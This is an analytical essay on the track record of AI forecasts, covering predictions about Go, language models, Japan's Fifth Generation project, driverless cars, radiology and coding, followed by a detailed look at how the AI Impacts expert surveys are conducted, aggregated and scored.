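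Krizhevsky and colleagues write that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks over the next year or two. Because they switched so soon after a neural network won, they probably had no deep objection to the method and had doubted it because they had seen neural networks lose for years.

### Go, 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games in October 2015. The company kept the result private until January 2016, two months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Google's January announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), mentions experts who had expected such a win to take at least ten more years. Some had said so, but the forecasts differed greatly.

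| Year of forecast | Forecaster | When a computer would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | Perhaps in a hundred years or more |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chip designer | Within ten years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | In about four years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | "Maybe ten years" |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, poker researcher | Within five years at most |

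Hut's prediction is the most famous of these and the one with the least expertise behind it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* correctly attributes it to him, as a remark to the *New York Times*. A passage in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, from 2014, omits his name and gives the hundred-year estimate as something "the article said", which a reader could easily take for the newspaper's own conclusion after consulting several people.

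Coulom was much better placed to judge, since he had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. The blog Infoproc (2014) reproduces his guess from *Wired* magazine and the sentence that followed it: "But I do not like to make predictions." The *Wired* writer called this caveat wise and noted that Hsu had said much the same in 2007.

Hsu predicted almost exactly when computers would master Go, but his reasons were mostly wrong. He argued that brute-force search would work for Go as it had for chess. He expected that new ways of skipping bad moves would make the search manageable, that a program could store its analysis of one corner of the board and reuse it, and that by 2017 a machine could be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. ChessBase's *Forget chess* had also favored brute force. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied to Hsu that a newer technique,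 Monte Carlo search, was obviously more promising.

In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays out a position many times with random moves and prefers the moves that lead to wins most often. It then spends more of its time on the promising lines. The program doesn't need a formula for judging who is ahead, which Go programmers had been unable to write. An article in Communications of the ACM called the technique the most likely path to victory. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) expected that programs of this kind, with a little added knowledge of Go, would eventually match the grandmasters. They gave no date and did not mention neural networks. They also wrote that learning by self-play had not proved effective for programs that must learn any game from its rules.

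AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning, and it learned partly by playing against itself. Specialists in 2014 had foreseen the use of tree search, but they had reason to doubt much of the rest.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published his analysis the day before the match with Lee. He objected that nobody had ever surveyed experts on Go properly, and that people who called the victory a decade early were relying on "cherry-picked" opinions. Yamashita had continued the curve of program strength from 2011 and missed by only a year. Bowling had given his five-year maximum at a conference in 2015. (Brundage reported that conversation only after the win over Fan, so it is a recollection, if a recent one.)

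Brundage's main argument concerned hardware. The smallest of the many AlphaGo versions DeepMind tested ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip. It was rated around 2,200, barely stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips and was rated well above 3,000. A gap of 800 points means the stronger player wins about 99 games in 100, and much of this gap came from adding hardware. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while rival programs had one or two. Brundage thought a fair comparison had to allow for both hardware and team size, and that it wasn't obvious AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for them.

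Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew the opposite lesson. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in playing strength. He wrote that one could list many small technical steps on the way to AlphaGo, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go ability. If he is right, someone who follows the technology closely can still be badly surprised by a sudden jump in its abilities.

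The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Yudkowsky's graph plots progress by date while Brundage's accounts for resources. The historical curve did not hold resources constant. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists unequal hardware among the weaknesses of its data, noting that programs at one 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan. Before AlphaGo, the curve mostly showed what academics and hobbyists could do with the computers they had.

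Hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Brundage himself reports that AlphaGo's networks, without any tree search, beat all existing programs that used it. He also says nobody knew how well Crazy Stone would have played on a cluster of AlphaGo's size. Without that experiment, the adjusted trend is guesswork. Yamashita's success also looks a little lucky, because progress slowed after 2011 and he would probably have named a later year if he had repeated the exercise in 2014.

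To predict correctly in 2014 when a program would beat the best Go players, a forecaster needed to predict a business decision. Brundage mentions a gathering of game AI experts, about a year before he wrote, who generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. On public evidence, it was reasonable to forecast that a program would beat the best players within a few years if a rich laboratory tried hard. Outsiders would have found it much harder to judge whether a laboratory would try, though DeepMind's staff already knew.

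By late 2015, forecasters had better public evidence. Facebook's Go program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and a new version of another program, Zen, had also improved quickly. Both used neural networks. The ten-year forecast Coulom had made only eighteen months earlier was already too long.

Brundage made his own forecast of the match. He took DeepMind's figures for how playing strength rose with the number of graphics chips, extrapolated them to the longer thinking time AlphaGo would have against Lee, and estimated that it would play at about Lee's level. Allowing for improvements to the program as well, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance". It won four of the five games.

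### Language models, 2019 to 2022

Around the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, in February 2019, some people already expected known methods to keep improving with more data and compute. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that general methods that use a lot of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". His claim was about methods and did not include a date or a particular achievement.

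The blogger Scott Alexander was more specific in an essay on GPT-2 that same February. Häggström (2026) quotes him at length in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Alexander guessed that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, since it could not count past five without mistakes. But he thought a very similar program with a thousand times more training data and compute would learn to add from the pattern in sentences containing "plus".

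That forecast includes a mechanism, and people could soon check it. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. In OpenAI's tests, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right and a quarter of four-digit ones, so it partly fulfilled the forecast with a smaller boost than Alexander had specified. He then moved on to P versus NP, the open problem of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, and imagined a program with near-infinite data and compute. No experiment could refute a claim about near-infinite resources, so it deserves much less credit as a forecast, even if it looks suggestive now.

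Häggström wrote his post two days after the announcement of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had remembered Alexander using that problem as his example, but he acknowledges that when he looked it up, he found he had misremembered. Without the written essay to check, he would have credited Alexander with an even more impressive prediction than the one Alexander made.

Most language researchers did not share this faith in scale. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, 327 recently published researchers responded, about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve every important practical NLP problem, given the resources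 that could exist this century. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, of the kind linguists use. Over 72% said the field was focusing too much on scale, and 30% expected funding and jobs to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

The survey shows that most respondents doubted that scale alone would be enough, but it does not show that they failed to foresee ChatGPT. The statement about scale is extreme, since a single important problem that needed a new idea would make it false. A researcher could reject it and still expect a fluent chatbot by the end of the year. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. The results provide very little evidence about when respondents expected advances, and none about public demand for a chatbot.

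Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of the others would agree with each statement. For the one about scale, the average guess was 47%, almost three times the true figure and the largest error in the survey, perhaps because believers in scale were more vocal. A historian who relied on the essays and online arguments of 2022 could make the same mistake and conclude that nearly half the field held this view.

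The researchers who built MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests, made a clearer forecast. When the benchmark appeared in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 article by Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, quotes the researchers as saying that, if trends continued, progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". By June 2022, a Google model called Minerva had reached 50%. Google had given a very large language model extra training on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers. Because these methods went beyond scale, the researchers were largely right about what progress would require. But the progress came within eighteen months, so anyone who took their forecast to mean that it would be slow was wrong.

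Cotra also collects statements from researchers who were surprised. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the US Senate in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, said he had felt it would be "hundreds of years" before anything remotely like a human mind. Both men spoke after the event, but their testimony still has some value because people usually claim more foresight in hindsight than they had, although a very large shock can lead them to claim less.

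The effect on the public may have been the hardest part to foresee. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, says that many people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI risk, were arguably unprepared for a "ChatGPT moment", when the public could try such a system and sense how fast AI was advancing. Some of them, including the essay's author, had pictured progress in bigger jumps. The essay says a ChatGPT moment became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but acknowledges that this might be hindsight bias. A commenter pointed out that work from 2015 and 2018 had already argued that companies would have strong financial reasons to release increasingly capable AI. Another reader replied that he had owned the book but missed the argument because it was in chapter 22.

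### Insight or luck?

People rediscovered that chapter because its argument had turned out to be right. Most old statements are never reread, and which ones are depends on the outcome. After a breakthrough, people quote those who predicted it and a few sceptics whose denials now look funny. They have no reason to quote the enthusiasts for methods that failed, or the sceptics who were right about those methods. If Go programs had stalled at amateur level, writers would now be quoting Hut for his wisdom and Hsu as another overconfident engineer. In 2014 the *Wired* article already cited Hsu's forecast as a reason for caution.

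With enough forecasters, some will be right by luck. Suppose that in 2007 a hundred people had each picked a random year from 2008 to 2027 for a program to first beat a top Go player. On average, fifteen would have been within a year of the correct date, 2016, and each could now show a dated prediction. Finding a correct forecast is therefore not evidence of insight, since a reader who looked for one would find it even if everyone had guessed.

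A correct forecast is stronger evidence of expertise when the reader chose the forecaster before checking the result. If an expert predicts the date to within a year 60% of the time and a guesser does so 15% of the time, a hit then favours expertise by four to one. Readers can do this by selecting people for their position or earlier record, or by reading everything that one magazine published on a subject in a given year, and counting the misses as well as the hits.

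A forecaster's reasons also help to tell insight from luck. Hsu's forecast came true, but AlphaGo's designers reported that it examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. A person who trusted Hsu's reasoning would have invested in the wrong kind of machine. He deserves some credit because, when the best programs still lost to good amateurs, he saw and said that growing computing power would make a great difference. Werbos and Alexander named no year, but each gave a mechanism that later experience bore out, which is harder to do by chance. Bowling gave a good date, but Brundage's account includes no reasons for it, so nobody can now tell how much Bowling knew.

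Researchers who had good reasons for their predictions can still have mixed records. Hinton was right about neural networks long before they succeeded, but by his own account he rejected backpropagation for over a year before he helped make it famous. Selective quotation could make him look either prophetic or stubborn.

Repeated success would be the best evidence. Of a hundred guessers in the Go example, only about two would come within a year of the truth for two unrelated breakthroughs, and probably none would for three. But almost nobody has left precise, dated forecasts of several breakthroughs. Brundage comes closer than most. In the spring after his forecast of the Lee match, he extrapolated AI scores on Atari games and predicted that the median would be around 190% to 250% of a human player's by the end of 2016. Two DeepMind papers later that year reported medians near the bottom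 and the top of his range. Both of his forecasts assumed that recent gains would continue, and both concerned game-playing programs from the same laboratory, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

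## Predicted advances that came late

Other advances surprised people by not arriving when predicted. A forecaster can miss a date because the ability is harder to build than it looked, or because people are slow to use it once it exists. Sometimes the prediction is too vague to tell whether it came true.

The classic precedent is Herbert Simon's 1957 chess prediction, which came true thirty years late. He made it in a speech that he published with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech's three other predictions: within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". The psychology prediction could hardly fail, because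 any theory written in ordinary prose consists of qualitative statements. Simon never conceded that he had been wrong, and in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

### Harder than it looked

In the autumn of 1981, a Japanese committee proposed a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic. The *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), from JIPDEC, a non-profit body backed by government and industry, gave 1990 as the target year for prototypes and expected wide use during the 1990s. Many of its targets were precise enough to score. A translation system would handle 100,000 words at 90% accuracy,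 with human translators doing the rest, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation. A dictation typewriter would have a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, and a Go program would reach the first amateur grade.

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. According to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, it cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years and produced five models of a machine in which many processors drew logical conclusions at once. The hardware was behind schedule when the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a complaint that the current machine had 64 processors, although the Japanese had first spoken of 1,000. One of the later models had 512. The project mostly did not produce the abilities that the machines were supposed to support. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project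 in Japan*, reproduces a *New York Times* report from June 1992 that the project was ending "having failed to meet many of its ambitious goals", and that the government would give its software to anyone who wanted it.

The project had defenders. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, conceded that some speech forecasts had been over-ambitious but called the project a major success, mainly for its influence on how governments organise research. He also argued that the planners had no alternative to logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". But David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in the year the project began, so the alternative was closer than that, though hardly anyone knew. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, wrote that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. That seems inconsistent with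 the 1981 report, which listed meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was more careful than his admirers. Creative Computing (1984) reported that he thought it unrealistic to expect, within the first ten years, the broad applications described in a book by the American researcher Edward Feigenbaum.

As of late 2026, neural networks far exceed the 1981 targets for translation and dictation, and Go programs surpassed the best human players a decade ago. The committee had a good idea of what people would want from computers, but it was wrong about when these advances would come and which methods would produce them.

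In the 1980s, American companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Enthusiasts imagined a program that would pool the knowledge of many medical specialists and diagnose better than any doctor. *Fortune* magazine wrote in 1984 that such programs were "years and years away". The useful systems remained limited to narrow tasks, and the boom ended within a few years. In 2026 people take medical questions to language models, which don't need specialists to write their rules.

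Some specialists anticipated this disappointment. Muehlhauser quotes the opening of a 1984 panel that introduced the phrase "AI winter". At that panel, the researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and could end in disaster. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank objected that the celebrated programs mostly ran twenty-year-old techniques on cheaper computers. That was a checkable reason to expect the systems to stay limited, so I would count this failure as foreseeable in 1984.

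Ford and Tesla both missed public deadlines for driverless cars. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service in 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it wound down Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. It began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in a small service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat.

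In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By then cars could drive themselves on well-mapped streets in good weather. Driving almost anywhere was much harder, because a car that can handle 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest, and test drives seldom include the rare ones. In 2026 driverless taxis operate commercially in several cities, but people still drive nearly all cars.

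### Software that reads scans, and the people who still read them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. Most retellings leave out the second estimate.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks Hinton's prediction about radiologists as missed. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there was still a shortage. But the site counts the prediction as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, whereas Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them. The headcount shows that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, though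 it doesn't measure how well software reads scans.

Hinton was closer on that question. In January 2020 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its program had read mammograms more accurately than all six radiologists in a comparison. But radiologists also read many other kinds of image, talk to colleagues and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and no program could do all of that by 2021. Even where a program was good enough, a hospital had to buy it, fit it into its routines and decide who was liable for its mistakes. Slow adoption and Hinton's narrow view of the job therefore each explain part of his error. The ten-year version of his prediction ends in 2026, with radiologists still in demand. In a projection cited in the Ledger, their number grows by a quarter by 2055 but the shortage continues.

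### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

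He did not say whose code he meant, whether to count lines or finished changes, or how to count a line that a person rewrites. He was clearly wrong about September 2025 if he meant all the code in the world, but roughly on time, by his own account, if he meant Anthropic's. The worldwide share also depends on adoption, because companies that don't use coding models keep it down however good the models are. A forecast that "AI will produce at least 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's main codebase in September 2025" would have been much less quotable, but someone with access to the codebase could have checked it in an afternoon.

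In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

A larger collection of predictions might give a fairer picture than a few famous cases. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, compiled for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

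Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that it was about 15 to 25 years away. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts predicted any better than non-experts. They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

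The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for advanced machine intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes him guessing in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected to wait another 24 years for an "ultraintelligent machine", until around 1994, give or take ten years.

The comparison between experts and others rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 entries in it were labelled "expert authority", exactly the supposed number of experts. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016),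 in a post of the same name, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

Armstrong then counted the statements again by group. AI Impacts (2015), which maintains a corrected version of the data, calculated median dates for statements made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Share predicting AI 10–25 years ahead | Share predicting more than 75 years | Median date in statements since 2000 |
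|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups did differ, though the last two medians are based on six people each. Predictions still cluster at 10 to 25 years, but much less among ordinary AI researchers than among people who had staked their careers on AGI. None of this shows which group was more accurate. The median date in the original collection was 2030, so about half of the predictions are not yet due. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence, because a fifty-year forecast made in 1990 could not have failed by 2012.

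Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why early dates are more likely to be published. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that such effects make the median public date less than a decade too early, which is too little to explain why Good was wrong.

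### Are AI forecasts habitually too optimistic?

Conversable Economist draws a common lesson from Simon and Newell, that the people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by progress that they understate the difficulties. A good reason to believe this is that people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. Company leaders also have products to sell and money to raise. By AI Forecast Ledger's count, only one of the five forecasts settled so far came true, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

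By its own description, though, the Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be dramatic and have short deadlines, so its score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Some of the older misses also sound worse in retelling than they were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, and that the article contained plain errors, including the name "Ronald Turing". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level machines were more than fifty years away. The database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, so the expert-systems boom probably did not bring a second wave of such predictions.

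Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every kind of forecaster had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Company leaders were the main exception, and they overestimated it only slightly. The Conversable Economist post was also badly timed, describing machines in April 2020 as still a considerable distance from Simon's vision, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-3.

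In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes making the same mistake. As a journalist in 2015, he dismissed worries about advanced AI, partly because mainstream computer scientists and financial institutions seemed unconcerned. He now thinks those institutions were poor guides and gives more weight to the people who took the idea seriously. He adds that two forecasters from that circle, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, did very well in their forecasts for 2025, and that their main error was to expect too little revenue for AI companies, which suggests that even adoption can outpace forecasts.

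Matthews picked his forecasters after they had succeeded, which is the same fault as picking Hinton's forecast about radiologists after it had failed. He also works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk. But I find his argument stronger as a reply to people who discount every bold forecast on principle. The optimists of the 1960s all made the same mistake about how hard intelligence was, and the forecasters of 2025 who expected slow progress all misjudged the same acceleration. Dozens of misses may therefore amount to only two or three independent lessons, which are too few to establish a rule that AI arrives late or that it arrives early.

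## Surveys of AI researchers

Collections of public predictions include only people who chose to make one. People running a survey put the same question to everyone on a list at the same time, and keep the answers even of those who turn out to be wrong.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions have hardly changed, so answers from different years can be compared.

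### How the Expert Survey works

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team invited researchers who had published in the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used only two of these, NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the team wrote to around 20,000 people, offered payment and sent many reminders. About 15% took part, which is a normal rate for a survey of this size.

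The views of the other 85% are therefore unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The invitation said only that the topic was the future of AI progress, which should limit this bias. AI Impacts was able to measure one bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

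The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider whether such machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

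The analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three points to get a full forecast. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves in which two numbers set the shape and the scale. The fitted curve shows the probability that the respondent would presumably give for the years between and beyond those points. It always climbs towards 100%, so using it assumes that every respondent believes HLMI will arrive eventually. The curve can't always pass exactly through all three points because it has only two adjustable numbers.

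The analysts then average the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *N* is the number of respondents, *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability of HLMI by year *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the combined forecast. The survey's headline date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. An average of probabilities can differ a lot from the middle answer, so this may not be the date that the typical researcher expects, although news reports often describe it that way. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 80%, the combined forecast is 35%, but the middle person said 20%. The combined forecast would be 10% if one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by a given year and the rest thought it impossible.

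Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining both require judgment calls. Even small choices can change the result. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059 as the headline date for that year's survey, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

### Thirteen years in one year

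The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2061. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a date of 2060. The date hardly moved in those six years, during which researchers published the transformer and GPT-3. The survey in autumn 2023 had 2,778 respondents and a date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the year before the 2023 survey.

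Researchers apparently changed their minds. The new respondents from four extra venues do not seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool had no notable effect on opinion. At first sight, a shift of thirteen years in one year makes the 2022 answer look almost worthless.

The change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023 looks more reasonable when stated as a probability. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at about 33%, which the 2023 respondents raised to 50%. That doubles the odds, from about 1:2 to 1:1, which a year that included GPT-4 could reasonably justify. The date for a 50% chance moved 13 years because each year in that part of the curve adds only about 1.3 percentage points, so even a modest change in probability shifts the date by many years.

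Treating 2060 as expert knowledge was still a mistake, because the answer depended heavily on one year of news. Specialists already knew part of that news, since GPT-3 had been public for two years before the 2022 survey. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so good forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier. These revisions both went in the same direction, although two are too few to prove much.

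Opinions about concrete tasks also changed far less than opinions about HLMI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions on tasks such as folding laundry. On average, the date by which researchers gave a task an even chance of being achieved moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 dates moved later. Nearer dates have less room to move, but the thirteen-year shift for HLMI was about a third of the remaining wait, while one year was a much smaller share of the wait for most tasks. Perhaps researchers learned something in 2023 about how abilities would combine, but it is at least as likely that their answers about HLMI followed the general mood because the concept is so abstract.

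AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". By the time the report came out, AI had already reached some milestones earlier than respondents had forecast, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, for which Todd cites a median date of about 2054.

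### How the wording changes the answer

Forecasts of HLMI depend heavily on whether a survey asks for the year by which it will have a given chance of arriving or for the probability that it will arrive by a given year, though both questions should produce the same forecast. In 2023, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who had to name years, and after 34 years among people who had to name probabilities. The survey assigned the two groups at random, so the wording must have caused most of the gap.

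Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The headline forecast of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups who appear to disagree by 17 years, which is more than the shift from 2022 to 2023. The shift was still real, because both surveys used both versions, and even the slower 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

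A second change of wording has an even larger effect. Some respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" means that every occupation is fully automatable. The 2023 respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. The 2022 figure was 2164, and the 2016 survey also found a gap of more than sixty years. Yet a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

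Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Before answering, people in the occupations group had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "tasks" does not bring to mind. They may have pictured physical work, or assumed that employers must adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

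None of these explanations makes the two dates consistent for someone who follows the definitions. Most respondents probably did not have a date in mind before the survey, and worked one out from cues in the question. The round numbers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, also suggest that people were guessing. The median respondent there expected a 10% chance of full automation in 50 years, a 50% chance in 100 and a 90% chance in 200.

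If human-level AI arrives in 2035, future historians could quote the 2023 survey's date of 2116 to argue that nobody saw it coming, or its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to argue the opposite.

### Scoring the milestones of 2016

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Levermore (2023) checked the milestone forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

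The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore therefore counted forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a laboratory to build the system. He looked for public evidence that an AI had done each task. He estimated that the median forecasts implied about nine of the 32 milestones would have been met, and judged that ten had been, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15.

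Sorting his results by the probability that researchers had given shows how well calibrated they were:

| Median forecast | Milestones | Judged met |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

This is a respectable record, given how few milestones are in the upper rows. For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated. For example, a milestone given a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%.

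Two versions of Levermore's post give different scores, 0.21 on AI Impacts' main site and 0.19 on its blog. Both are dated 1 March 2023, with no indication of which is newer. The figures here come from the main site's version, because applying Levermore's rule to his table of milestones gives 0.2125.

Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored if all their predicted dates had been later or earlier. If every wait had been 1.2 times as long, the score would have risen to 0.25, and at 1.5 times it would have been 0.27. Shortening the waits by the same factors gives 0.24 and 0.29. The researchers' original predictions scored better than all four alternatives. Levermore concluded that they had been "in general pretty accurate" and that sceptics of the survey should trust it slightly more.

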